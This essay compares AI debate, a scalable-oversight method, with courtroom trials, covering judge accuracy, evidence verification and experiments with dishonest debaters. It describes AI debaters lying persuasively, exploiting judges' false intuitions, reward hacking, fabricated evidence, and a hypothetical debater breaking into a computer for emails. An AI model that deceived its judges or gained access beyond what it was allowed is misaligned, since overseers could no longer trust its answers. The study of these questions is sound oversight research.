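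Equal skill is hard to arrange because a model may argue one side better than the other. When GPT-4 played the consultant, judges found the right answer 87% of the time if it was arguing for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time if it was arguing for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so badly that judges could tell. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4's weakness helped judges find the truth, but it may come partly from training that made the model helpful and honest, and a future model could lie much better. Michael and colleagues warn developers not to weaken the dishonest debater artificially, because a successful way of lying might then appear only once models are far more capable, when honest debaters have had no practice in answering it.

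Even equal skill would only remove the luck of who has the better lawyer. Frankel compares the litigator's devices to weapons that are "equally lethal for heroes and villains". The same devices that expose liars also discredit honest witnesses. If two copies of a model both know a trick that works on the judge, the debate is fair, but that is no reason to expect the truth to win.

Surprise evidence should be less of a problem in AI debate. Findley's complaint about it concerns criminal cases, where both sides can keep much of their evidence secret before trial, with exceptions such as the state's duty to disclose material that helps the defendant. Discovery is broader in civil cases. In Michael and colleagues' debates, both debaters had read the whole story, and neither could count on having the last word, because the judge could always ask for another round. But the judge could also stop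 at any time, and in a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had decided after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the point that convinced them. Requiring one more round in these cases would be an easy fix, much easier than changing the rules of criminal disclosure.

The answer about cost is only half right. Frankel wrote that American trials were so tortured that the system was barely tolerable only because most defendants never had one. An extra hour of argument between two AI systems costs very little, but an extra hour of a judge's attention costs as much as it ever did. Michael and colleagues accounted for this in their scoring. A judge received the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave each answer a 50% probability at the start and heard no debate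 would score −1. Judges did better than that after debates between people, averaging −0.89, but worse after debates between copies of GPT-4, averaging −1.20.

Better debaters would waste less of human judges' time, but an AI judge would still have to decide most training debates. As in plea bargaining, most cases would never reach the people who are supposed to decide them. This is still better than plea bargaining, because the AI judge considers the arguments and no defendant is pressed into giving up a good case. But an AI judge brings back the danger of reward hacking.

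Michael and colleagues do not claim to answer the fifth criticism, distortion. They call it an open question whether weighing two hostile versions of the facts leads to the truth. Findley describes how lawyers distort testimony by coaching witnesses in private, and cites research in which rehearsal made even lying witnesses more persuasive. Coaching cannot change the text of a story, so AI debate avoids part of this problem whenever the judge can see the source. But the debater still chooses what to quote and how to explain it. It has also rehearsed more than any witness, since training consists of arguing repeatedly and reinforcing the arguments that win.

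Findley and Frankel explain the failures of trials differently, and their explanations have different implications for AI debate. Findley notes that the theory of adversarial trials assumes roughly equal opponents, and thinks there is little hope of exposing the truth without them. If inequality is the main problem, AI debate can avoid it. Frankel mainly objects that advocates want to win and that the truth often gets in their way. AI debate rewards only winning, so on his account it would keep the worst feature of trials even if the two sides were identical.

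### Why not a neutral investigator?

Someone who accepts Frankel's diagnosis might want to replace the two AI debaters with one AI magistrate, like the neutral judge who leads an inquisitorial trial. Michael and colleagues reply that this proposal assumes what debate is supposed to achieve.

1. A neutral magistrate is useful only if they want to find the truth, or at least have no reason to hide it.
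2. A state can get fairly close to this with a person, by choosing someone with no stake in the case and paying them the same whoever wins.
3. An AI system's aims come from its training, so a developer who wanted an AI magistrate would have to reward it for investigating honestly.
4. To do that, somebody would have to recognise an honest investigation when they saw one. On questions that people cannot check, nobody can.

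The argument works against simply appointing an AI magistrate, because the magistrate would need to be honest to begin with. It does not show that debate produces honesty, and if debate fails too, developers can rely on neither approach.

AI debate can also borrow from the inquisitorial system, because the human judge could do the investigating. Michael and colleagues' judges already do some of this, since they can ask questions between rounds and tell a debater what it still has to prove. In early trials without questions from the judge, judges were left with basic confusions that nobody cleared up, and debates often ended too soon because the honest debater overestimated the strength of its case. In consultancies, experienced judges learnt to ask for particular lines of the story, sometimes picked at random, in the hope of catching the consultant in a contradiction. So AI debate is already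 a mixture of the adversarial and inquisitorial systems. But a judge's investigation is limited by what the judge knows to ask, which is a worse handicap for somebody supervising a superhuman system than for a magistrate investigating a burglary.

Findley does not recommend a purely inquisitorial process. He fears that American prosecutors would bring their wish for convictions into it, and that investigators of any kind tend to notice whatever confirms their first theory. He proposes an optional system in which lawyers alternate between prosecuting and defending, and both sides guide the investigation together before they argue about its results. Self-play already goes further than this alternation, since one model argues both sides all the time, but few experiments include anything like the joint investigation. An AI version might have the two debaters agree on what evidence to collect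 before either knows which answer it will defend. This could help even if neither debater were honest, but only if neither could tell in advance which evidence would suit it.

### What remains in dispute

Both objections can be right, because they are about different features of a trial. The comparison is too harsh in that AI debate can easily match the two sides' resources, and too favourable in that AI debate has no equivalent of a subpoena that makes a company hand over its emails. A single feature can also support both objections. A debate that runs for fifty rounds gives the honest side time to explain new physics, but it also gives the dishonest side time to wear down the judge.

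Researchers can easily vary the number of rounds or give one debater fewer documents, but the worry about debaters far more capable than any lawyer is harder to test because no such debater exists. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the core difficulty of debate research is simulating the gap between people and superhuman AI. A weak model standing in for the human judge may follow the arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise, and Carro and colleagues had mixed results with model judges.

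The two views leave the following points in dispute:

- whether the errors of courts tell us much about a procedure meant only to find the truth, given that trials also have to end disputes
- how much of a court's accuracy comes from evidence that advocates cannot invent, and whether verified quotes can do the same job
- whether losing a debate deters lying as well as a perjury charge or the loss of a licence does
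- whether a debater can have anything like the reputation of a lawyer who will face the same judge next month
- whether assigned sides and penalties for unanswered points, which tournaments use, reward truth or only thoroughness
- whether a judge can tell a long, sound argument from a long, flawed one when neither debater can find the flaw
- whether people can judge debaters who do not think like people and argue better than any of them
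- whether errors matter less when a verdict is one of thousands used in training, or more because the model learns from them

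## Whether trials aim at truth or at settling disputes

A jury that acquits a guilty person may have misread the evidence, or it may have correctly concluded that the defendant was probably guilty but acquitted because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof. Only the misreading should worry designers of AI debate, where the judge is supposed to pick the better answer. Court statistics don't distinguish these two kinds of acquittal, so how well those statistics measure truth-finding depends on what else courts are trying to do.

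### Truth, settlement and acceptance

Rule 102 names truth as a purpose of the law of evidence, and Frankel agrees in principle, since trials happen because people disagree about facts. But he complains that the adversarial system "rates truth too low among the values" that courts serve. He proposes making lawyers pursue the truth, for instance by telling the court about relevant evidence they do not plan to use. Still, he does not think truth is the only goal. He accepts as good law a skilled defence lawyer's reminder to jurors that the question is whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not whether the client did it. He would choose liberty over truth if he had to, though he doubts the choice is that stark.

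Some defenders of partisan advocacy say that it serves the truth. In 1958, a joint conference of American lawyers and law schools published a report, largely written by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, which argued that someone who investigates a case alone soon settles on a familiar explanation and fits later facts to it, whereas two advocates keep the case open until the judge has heard both sides. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* describes an experiment that gives this some support. The psychologist John Thibaut and his colleagues varied what decision-makers learnt about earlier, similar cases. The outcomes of those cases influenced people who used an inquisitorial procedure but not people who used an adversarial one. This is encouraging for AI debate, which copies the opposed presentation used in trials.

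Other writers put settlement first. Henry Hart and John McNaughton, who taught law at Harvard, called a lawsuit a society's last means of settling a dispute peacefully. On this view, a court has to decide when the parties ask it to, on the evidence they have brought, while a historian can wait for a better document. *Logical Relevance* (1959) describes cases in which a court's work is most like that of other disciplines, such as deciding whether the defendant fired the shot, whether goods matched the seller's description, or whether a claimant is the dead person's child. It concludes that even these problems "are quite different" from those in other fields.

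The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška argued in *The Faces of Justice and State Authority* (1986) that the purpose of a trial depends on the kind of state that holds it. Where the state mostly leaves people to run their own affairs, a trial is there to resolve their conflict, and a judge has little reason to investigate a fact that both sides accept. Where the state uses trials to carry out its policies, a false finding defeats the purpose, so officials investigate for themselves. AI debate is two-sided like the first kind of trial but needs the accuracy of the second. Suppose two copies of a model share a false belief about a drug's side effects, so neither challenges it. In a private lawsuit, which has to satisfy only the people arguing, the court could accept an undisputed error because the people it affects have agreed to it. AI debate looks weaker than a lawsuit because the error affects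 someone outside the debate, the patient who will take the drug.

Nesson (1986), in *Agent Orange Meets the Blue Bus*, argues that in law the "probable" outcome is the one that best achieves "a just and acceptable resolution" of the dispute. In a well-known puzzle he uses, an unidentified bus injures somebody, and the only evidence is that most such accidents, say 80%, involve one company's blue buses. The company is probably responsible, but Nesson thinks people would still not be satisfied that a blue bus caused this injury, and a verdict against the company would logically apply to every similar accident. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, discusses a legal rule that denies compensation despite 80% certainty, and says that the moral intuition behind it appears to have wide appeal. But over 100 such accidents, refusing compensation would be wrong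 about 80 times and granting it about 20 times. A judge in an AI debate about who owned the bus should rely on the 80% figure.

Nesson's main example is John Lilley, who handled Agent Orange, a defoliant containing the poison dioxin, during the Vietnam War and died of leukaemia in 1976. A doctor was prepared to say that dioxin had caused the illness, based on Lilley's exposure, the pattern and timing of his symptoms, and research on animals and on people in industrial accidents. Judge Weinstein rejected the claim without a trial because no acceptable study of veterans had found a causal connection. Nesson thinks the judge confused law with science. A scientist can wait for more results before judging, but a doctor has to choose a treatment and a court has to rule for one side.

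Developers intend AI debate for questions at the edge of knowledge too, but during training nobody needs a ruling. A judge who cannot tell which debater is right can report a probability of 50%, and the developer can drop the question. This gives AI debate an advantage over a court, if its designers let the judge express doubt instead of always naming a winner.

### Different procedures for facts and for interests

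In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker based their recommendation about procedure on the purpose of the proceeding. The article followed a decade of proposals for a "science court" to settle technical disputes without political interference. President Ford's administration supported the idea in 1976, but it lapsed after he lost the election, and nobody ever held a test case.

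Thibaut and Walker's theory, as Sevier explains it, distinguishes *cognitive conflicts*, such as a disagreement between scientists, in which everyone gains from the right answer, from *conflicts of interest*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They treat all litigation as a conflict of interest, even a trial over who committed a murder. In their theory, the court has to establish the facts, but mainly to reach a fair outcome between the parties.

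Thibaut and Walker then compare procedures by who controls the gathering and selection of information. A judge who controls it can follow a single plan for finding what the case needs. If the parties control it, the information may be biased, but they are more likely to think the outcome fair because they could shape it. Thibaut and Walker therefore recommend inquisitorial procedures for cognitive conflicts and adversarial ones for conflicts of interest.

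By this standard, AI debate uses the wrong procedure. A disagreement over whether a mathematical proof is correct is a cognitive conflict, meaning a dispute about what is true, yet AI debate has two opponents argue it. The main benefit that Thibaut and Walker claim for adversarial procedures is that even the losing side feels it had a fair hearing, which does not matter when the loser is an AI debater.

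Michael and colleagues give the best reply in their argument against a neutral AI magistrate. In Thibaut and Walker's idealised picture, scientists want to know the answer, so one of them can safely run the inquiry. An AI developer has no disinterested investigator to appoint, so AI debate deliberately creates a conflict of interest over a factual question.

The evidence is also less one-sided than the recommendation. Lind, Thibaut and Walker asked people to gather facts and pass them on to a court, either as an advocate for a client or as a neutral investigator. Both groups were about equally diligent, but advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while investigators passed on nearly the same proportion of helpful and harmful ones. Leaving out a fact harms the court most when the other side hasn't found it, because an opponent who knows the fact will mention it.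 Debaters who share the same material avoid that problem, although the opponent still has to notice which facts matter.

### Rules that give up accuracy

Courts sometimes exclude the truth on purpose. Attorney-client privilege, for example, rests on the theory that clients will speak freely only if their lawyers keep what they say confidential. Frankel asks whether it would be so bad for a client to be "stuck with the truth" instead of having an ally who helps to conceal it. He does not claim to have settled the question, and Alschuler's reply, *The Search for Truth Continued, the Privilege Retained* (1982), defends the privilege.

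American courts also exclude much of the evidence police obtain through unlawful searches. A gun found in an illegal search is as good evidence as one found in a legal search, but excluding it gives the police a reason to obey the law. Frankel quotes the judge Walter Schaefer, who complained that courts were trying the conduct of police and prosecutors in cases where everyone knew the defendant was guilty. Schaefer accepted this when it protected other important values, but thought many of the obstacles had little or no moral justification.

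Rules that make verdicts final work in a similar way. Someone who loses a lawsuit generally cannot bring the same claim again just because a better witness has turned up. In the United States, a state cannot retry a defendant for the same offence after an acquittal, even if he later confesses. These rules let people get on with their lives and prevent prosecutors from repeating a trial until a jury convicts. They also leave some verdicts standing after people learn they are wrong.

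AI debate does not need finality, because a developer who discovers that a judge was mistaken can change the score and train the model again. On this point, AI debate looks stronger than a court. But a developer might reasonably exclude improperly obtained evidence for the same reason that courts do, even if this makes the judgment less accurate. Suppose a debater wins by quoting private emails that it broke into a computer to read. The emails may be genuine, but counting them would reward the break-in, and training would make such behaviour more likely.

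### The standard of proof

Criminal trials sacrifice some accuracy for another value even when the jury hears all the evidence. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In that spirit, suppose a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty.

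1. A conviction is wrong with probability 1 − p and then costs 10, so its expected cost is 10(1 − p).
2. An acquittal is wrong with probability p and then costs 1, so its expected cost is p.
3. Convicting is better only if 10(1 − p) is less than p, which means that p must be above 10/11, or about 91%.

If both errors were equally bad, the same calculation would put the threshold at 1/2. That is roughly the standard in civil cases, where a claim has to be more likely true than false.

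The table applies the ten-to-one weighting to two groups. The first is 100 defendants, each 80% likely to be guilty. The second is 25 prisoners in a yard, from a hypothetical case of Nesson's that Shaviro discusses. Of these prisoners, 24 murder a guard together while the other hides in a shed, and nothing shows which one hid.

| Group and verdict | Wrongful acquittals | Wrongful convictions | Total errors | Weighted cost |
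|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 defendants, acquit all | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 defendants, convict all | 0 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| 25 prisoners, acquit all | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 25 prisoners, convict all | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Jurors who follow the rule acquit all 100 defendants and are wrong about 80 of them, even if they weigh the evidence perfectly. Convicting everyone would produce only 20 errors.

Now suppose the same court also tries 100 defendants who are each 95% likely to be guilty. It convicts them all and is wrong about five. Over both groups, 115 of its 200 verdicts match the facts, or 57.5%. A researcher might conclude that hearing two advocates is hardly better than tossing a coin, even though the jurors judged every probability correctly and convicting everybody would have been right 87.5% of the time. Counting only the convictions gives 95%, which misleads in the other direction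 because it leaves out every case in which the jurors had real doubts.

A criminal jury's single verdict has to express both what the jury believes and what should happen to the defendant. AI debate can avoid this problem by asking for the judge's probability, as Michael and colleagues did, and deciding separately what to do. If releasing dangerous software is ten times as bad as holding back safe software, a developer can require the judge's probability that a program is safe to be above 10/11 before releasing it. The training signal should still reflect the judge's actual estimate. If training counted every program with an 80% chance of being safe as dangerous, the system would learn to call those programs dangerous, which would usually be false.

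The prisoner example shows that even counting wrongful convictions as much worse than wrongful acquittals does not capture everything people want from a verdict. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, well above the threshold, yet people may be reluctant to let a jury convict any of them on this evidence. Acquittal would be the better choice only if a wrongful conviction were more than 24 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Shaviro suggests that people may be reluctant partly because the evidence is so starkly numerical. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, argues more generally that mathematical methods conflict too much with other important values for courts to use them widely, even if they made trials much more accurate. An AI debate does not punish the prisoner, so a debater who correctly says that a particular prisoner is probably guilty should win.

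Jurors may also apply the standard differently, with one convicting at 85% confidence and another only at 99%. *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* responds to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who objects that "beyond a reasonable doubt" is not a genuine standard because it makes the strength of the evidence depend on how confident jurors feel. He also thinks it acquits many guilty people. If he is right about the standard, an outside observer cannot correct for the threshold, because nobody knows what threshold each jury used.

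### Why a just verdict needs true facts

Courts still need the truth. If they only had to end disputes, they could toss a coin. In the examples from *Logical Relevance*, the court has to establish whether the facts fit a legal rule. A rule that sellers must pay for misdescribed goods makes the right seller pay only if the goods really were misdescribed. Although Nesson emphasizes acceptable verdicts, he also says that a court needs a conclusion about what happened before it can apply the law.

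Laudan's complaint about acquittals depends on the same idea, because acquitting a guilty person is a failure only if trials are supposed to get guilt right. Even the ten-to-one weighting makes sense only if there is a fact about who did it, since it counts one kind of mistake about that fact more heavily than the other. *Procedural Justice* (Solum, 2004) bases its theory on both a principle of accuracy and a principle of participation, so the parties' right to take part does not replace accuracy.

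If this is right, some court errors count as evidence about AI debate. When a lawyer makes an honest witness look like a liar, so the jury convicts an innocent person, the court has failed by its own standards, and an AI debater could use the same trick. But if a jury acquits a guilty person because the judge excluded the gun from evidence, the error shows nothing about whether jurors can follow an argument. To tell these errors apart, researchers would need to know what the jurors heard and how likely they thought guilt was, which court statistics do not record.

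### Acceptance without accuracy

Medieval courts settled some cases by ordeal or combat. *Problems and Projects in the Theory (and Practice) of Evidence Law* points out that these would have been reasonable ways to find facts if the religious beliefs behind them had been true. People who held those beliefs had reason to accept the results, but that did not make the results accurate.

Modern studies of trials often measure acceptance too. In research that Sevier summarises, Americans preferred the adversarial system and thought it fairer, while Dutch participants thought the same of the inquisitorial system. Both groups may simply have preferred the kind of trial they knew. In Sevier's own experiments, members of the public saw adversarial procedures as aimed mainly at fair treatment and inquisitorial ones at getting the facts right. They were also more willing to accept a decision when the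 procedure suited the dispute, such as an inquisitorial procedure for a dispute about facts. These findings concern what people believe and accept, so they don't show which procedure is more accurate.

A court can benefit when people accept its verdict, even if the verdict is wrong. According to *The Judicial Process and the Ascertainment of Fact*, a Lord Chief Justice once said that facts were whatever a jury found. If the jury found that the accused was not insane, he was not insane, whatever the doctors thought. This is absurd as a definition of fact, but courts need something like it, because the prison and the defendant's family have to act on one version of events. The same work suggests that the judicial process exists primarily to display "the might and majesty of the law", which a trial could do without finding out much about what happened.

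A wrong verdict in a trial can still settle a dispute, but a wrong verdict in an AI debate has no comparable benefit. If the judge wrongly decides that a bridge is safe, the bridge is still unsafe, and if the verdict is a training signal, it also teaches the model to repeat the mistake. In this respect AI debate looks weaker than a trial, because it has to be accurate to be useful. Its resemblance to a trial could even do harm if people trusted its answers as they trust courts before anyone had checked how often those answers were right.

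### Questions without an agreed answer

So far, the comparison has assumed that AI debate has a correct answer to aim at. Sevier opens with a court case in which it is unclear whether there is one. On a misty night in Michigan, Mary Churukian stopped at a flashing red light, drove into the intersection and collided with another car. Her lawyer stressed how hard the crossing would have been for anyone in those conditions. The other side asked how fast she had been driving, whether she had drunk alcohol and how much she had slept. The courts held that her negligence had contributed to the accident. One of the appeal judges wrote that visibility, speed and the width of the intersection had to be considered, but that the ultimate question, whether the approaching car was an immediate hazard, was a matter of human judgement.

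Two AI debaters could argue productively about the speed and the width. They could also argue about the hazard, but the judge would then partly be deciding how careful a driver ought to be. Sevier proposes placing disputes on a scale instead of sorting them into two kinds. A murder case in which the only question is who did it lies near one end, and a case about whether somebody behaved reasonably lies nearer the other. In his experiments, the public saw cases like the first as mostly about truth and cases like the second as mostly about justice. People also distinguished, within a single trial, between deciding whether the defendant is liable and deciding on the punishment.

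The holiday debate in Irving and colleagues' proposal also has no answer that is right for everybody. That causes little trouble, because the judge is the person going on holiday. If the judge prefers Bali after hearing the best arguments for Alaska, Bali is the right answer for that judge. But the judge's preferences don't settle a question that affects other people, such as whether a city should ban wood-burning stoves. Two honest judges could follow every argument and disagree because one cares more about clean air and the other about cheap heating. An accuracy figure would then be meaningless, and a developer who trained a system on one judge's verdicts would be teaching it that judge's priorities.

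Thibaut and Walker suggest two stages for disputes that mix facts and interests, which they consider rare but important. The first settles the facts and the second decides what would be fair, each with its own procedure. AI debaters could argue over how many illnesses the ban would prevent and how much it would add to heating bills, and leave the city's voters or council to weigh the two. This gives AI debate a clearer target than a trial has, because a jury often decides on facts and reasonableness together.

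The split is not always possible, however. Critics of the science court doubted that anyone could separate scientific facts from political and moral questions, and choosing which illnesses to count is already partly a judgement about what matters. The judge would therefore still have to make some value judgements. Courts deal with this by giving a jury the authority to decide what was reasonable, and people can accept the result because they accept the institution. Legitimacy therefore matters for AI debate on such questions too, and a developer who picks the judges would have to explain why those people should decide for everyone else.

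## Evidence that advocates cannot invent

To weigh clean air against cheap heating, a city needs to know how many people its stoves make ill. Two advocates cannot settle that for a judge if both can invent hospital records. Courts can compel people to hand over documents, even ones that damage their own case. AI debate has no such power, but its designers can let the judge see parts of a source that no debater can alter.

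Evidence that advocates cannot invent settles facts the judge can inspect, such as the wording of a letter. The judge still has to follow the reasoning from the letter to a conclusion, and a debater can mislead there without inventing anything. Much of the disagreement about debate experiments is about how much of the judges' accuracy came from inspecting evidence and how much from following arguments.

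### Getting documents from an unwilling party

Suppose a ladder collapses under a customer, who sues the manufacturer in a US federal court. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires each side to disclose, without being asked, the witnesses and documents it may use to support its own case. This does not cover a test report showing that the ladder was too weak, because the manufacturer does not want to use it. So the customer's lawyer uses Rule 34 to request every test of that model, and the manufacturer normally has thirty days to respond. The request can cover any relevant material that is not privileged, as long as the effort is proportionate to the case. If an outside laboratory did the tests, the lawyer can use a subpoena to legally order it to produce documents or testify.

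Under Rule 37, a company that hides a bad report can end up worse off than if it had handed it over. If the company ignores the request, the court may first order it to comply and pay the other side's costs. If it disobeys that order, the judge can tell the jury to treat the ladder's weakness as proved, refuse to hear the company's evidence on the point, or decide the whole case for the customer.

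Before the report can become an exhibit, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering it to give the jury enough reason to find that it is what that side claims, for example by calling the engineer who wrote it. This process, called authentication, shows only where the report came from. The jury still has to decide whether the engineer measured correctly.

*Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) limits what one side can demand from the other. After a tugboat sank and five of its crew drowned, a lawyer for the owners interviewed the survivors. The lawyer for one victim's family asked for the survivors' statements and an account of what they had said in conversation. The Supreme Court refused, because the family's lawyer could question the survivors himself and had shown no need for the other lawyer's files. The Court said that both sides should be able to learn the facts, but that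 lawyers need some privacy to work out their theories. Justice Robert Jackson added that discovery was not meant to let lawyers rely on their opponents' thinking.

In criminal cases, prosecutors have an additional duty to disclose evidence that favours the defendant if it matters to guilt or punishment. John Brady, on trial for murder in Maryland, admitted taking part in the crime but said that his companion had done the killing. Prosecutors withheld a statement in which the companion confessed to the killing, although Brady's lawyer had asked to see the companion's statements. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that withholding such evidence after a request violates due process, even if the prosecutors meant no harm. Later decisions dropped the need for a request.

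All these duties depend on whoever holds a damaging document to recognise it and hand it over. In 1999, a few weeks before Louisiana was due to execute John Thompson for murder, an investigator working for him found a laboratory report that prosecutors had never given to the defence. It showed that Thompson's blood type differed from that of the culprit in a robbery for which he had also been convicted. The robbery conviction had kept him from testifying at his murder trial. At a second murder trial, the jury acquitted him. Civil cases have the same weakness. In a 2007 patent trial between Qualcomm and Broadcom, a Qualcomm witness revealed under cross-examination that she had emails Broadcom had never seen. Qualcomm had withheld more than 46,000 relevant documents, and a judge ordered it to pay over $8 million, but Broadcom might never have found out if its lawyer had asked different questions.

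Discovery is also expensive. A company may have to search millions of emails, and the cost can push either side into settling a good case. A rich party can also hide an important email among a million harmless ones.

AI debate avoids some of this. Two copies of a model that have read the same file cannot hide its contents from each other, and they can read a million pages at little expense. But if the file is incomplete, neither copy can compel anyone to supply what is missing, as a court can.

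### The coin and the pixel

Irving and colleagues want debate to handle questions whose evidence is too large to show a judge, such as whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports a theory of the early universe. They would let the debaters reveal small parts of the picture, which works only if what they reveal "cannot be a lie". If a coin lands where the judge cannot see it, one debater can say heads and the other tails. Neither has anything useful to add, but a court could look for a witness who saw the coin land.

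In the handwritten-digit experiment in "AI safety via debate", the debaters could not invent evidence because the program supplied each pixel's value. The debaters were strong for such a simple game. They could try thousands of pixel sequences on the judge before each move, and the liar got an attempt with each of the nine false digits and won if any attempt succeeded.

The debaters' choices helped the judge so much partly because the pixels were genuine and partly because, in these games, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. When Irving and colleagues removed that requirement, the liar could change the story as the evidence came in, and any mistaken reading by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four, even though all the pixels were still genuine.

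The choice of what counted as evidence also mattered, because debaters could reveal only pixels from the pen stroke. An honest debater could not point to a blank space to show that part of an 8 was missing. Successful lies were mostly false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Most courts, by contrast, would let a lawyer prove that a signature was missing from a contract.

In their game with a photograph of a cat or a dog, each player could reveal one pixel in the whole debate. Irving and colleagues argue that this is enough because a player can also draw inferences when the opponent chooses not to reveal a pixel. Suppose Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob, who has to defend "dog", says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. If Bob knows that she has described the colours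 wrongly, he can reveal a pixel and win, so by not revealing one he in effect admits that she is right. The judge can therefore learn a lot while seeing almost none of the image, as long as any claim could be checked and Bob would gain by checking it.

### Stories with verified quotes

Michael and colleagues applied the idea to text. Their 19 participants were the 12 undergraduate debaters, six members of the research team and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The debates were about questions on science-fiction stories. Most readers given 45 seconds with the text had answered these questions wrongly, but all the readers with unlimited time had answered them correctly. The judge had to choose between the right answer and the wrong one that had tempted the most readers. General knowledge was little help with fictional stories, and in 91% of debates the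 judge's first estimate of the probability that each answer was right was between 45% and 55%.

A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotes. The system marked genuine quotes in yellow, and a panel beside the debate listed them in story order. One round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. If debates went on indefinitely, the debaters could reveal the whole text and the judges would no longer need them, so the small penalty for each extra round kept the judges dependent on them.

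Judges' accuracy was 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy, based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The result is less secure than that figure suggests, because consultancies began only in June, four months after the debates, and the group of debaters changed over time. Michael and colleagues estimate that the best possible score was about 92.5%, because the debaters thought some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

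Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did. Michael and colleagues suggest this is because a judge in a debate can believe a claim without a quote if the opponent fails to refute it, while a consultant has to back up everything. GPT-4 could not use quotes as well as people. It provided about a third as much new quoted text per round as human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared.

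The researchers also reviewed the wrong verdicts, about 25 in each condition, and recorded what caused each error. An error could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest debater played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
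| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debaters did not answer each other | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Question or marked answer was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | not applicable | 52% |

Over half of the mistakes in consultancies resemble failures of legal discovery, because the only person who had read the story withheld the important passage. An opponent with the same story removes that problem but still has to notice the passage. In almost half of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side failed to use evidence it had. Stronger debaters should make that mistake less often, but they would not necessarily help a judge who sees the quote and misses the argument, and they might be better at exploiting false intuitions.

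### When the judge can see everything

Hiding the story from the judge makes the experiment possible, but it also makes the judge unusually dependent on quotes. Superhuman AI systems may differ from people mainly in how well they reason, and a judge who has read the same documents as the debaters may still not see what follows from them. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues therefore compared tasks with and without a hidden text, drawing 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read, and a program marked each passage they quoted as verified or unverified.

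Debate's advantage on those three sets disappeared with the weakest judge model, and every judge did better when it read the article itself. On the text questions without a hidden article, the most informative comparisons used two judges that were weaker than the debaters but able to follow them. One gained a little from the debate, and the other's gain may have been due to chance. A judge as strong as the debaters did worse after reading the debate than when it answered alone.

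Kenton and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues on the same kind of story questions, in which verified quotes alone helped judges more than quotes and arguments together. They add that a quote checker may be unrealistic as a model of supervising superhuman systems. Elasky and colleagues read the earlier experiments similarly. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, so some of that advantage probably comes from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments.

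This need not contradict the comparison with consultancy, where judges did worse even though consultants also had quotes. An opponent may help mostly by quoting the passage that the other side left out. Debate would then still be useful for questions about long documents, but less promising for disputes in mathematics or logic, where there may be no decisive passage to find.

The strongest judge made mistakes even when it had all the evidence it needed. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that it had decided wrongly. Twelve were logic puzzles whose premises, such as "Fae is a cat", were in the question. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve were questions designed to tempt models into common misconceptions. Six of these were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing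 a convenient reading. Only one was impossible to settle without outside information. Discovery could have helped with that question, but not with the logic puzzles.

In another setup, one debater chose its answer and another opposed it. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right just as often. Judges were more accurate on these tasks when a lone adviser chose its own answer than when an opponent was present. But when the model chose wrongly, judges noticed much more often if it faced an opponent. Developers who intend to train on the verdicts therefore have reason to accept somewhat lower accuracy, because otherwise they would be rewarding the model's mistakes.

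### Evidence from outside the debate

Debaters arguing about the world need more than a fixed article. Michael and colleagues suggest letting them run computer programs in front of the judge, link to web pages and, for unsettled science, propose experiments. Kenton and colleagues left tools and code for later work in their 2024 study. In their 2026 experiment on mathematics, they told the judge that nobody could use search, a calculator or code. They also told the judge to count a solution as wrong if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the debater might have made the theorem up.

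That instruction works like a very strict rule of authentication. A court can send for the book in which a theorem appears, but the judge model cannot look up the source, so the debater has to replace the citation with a proof that the judge can read. This keeps out invented theorems, but it also excludes true ones and gives the judge more reasoning to follow.

A search tool would let the judge confirm that a theorem or statistic appears where the debater says it does, but not that the source's author was honest. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), one model criticised fabricated evidence and another improved it over several rounds. A single piece from the third round raised GPT-5's score for belief in a false claim to 85.4%. With fabricated evidence in front of it, the model changed 29% of its practical suggestions, often from cautious ones to harmful ones. A debater with web access could cite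 fabricated evidence it found online instead of writing its own. Its opponent could challenge that evidence, but the judge would then have to decide which website to trust, as a jury decides between witnesses.

### True facts and a false conclusion

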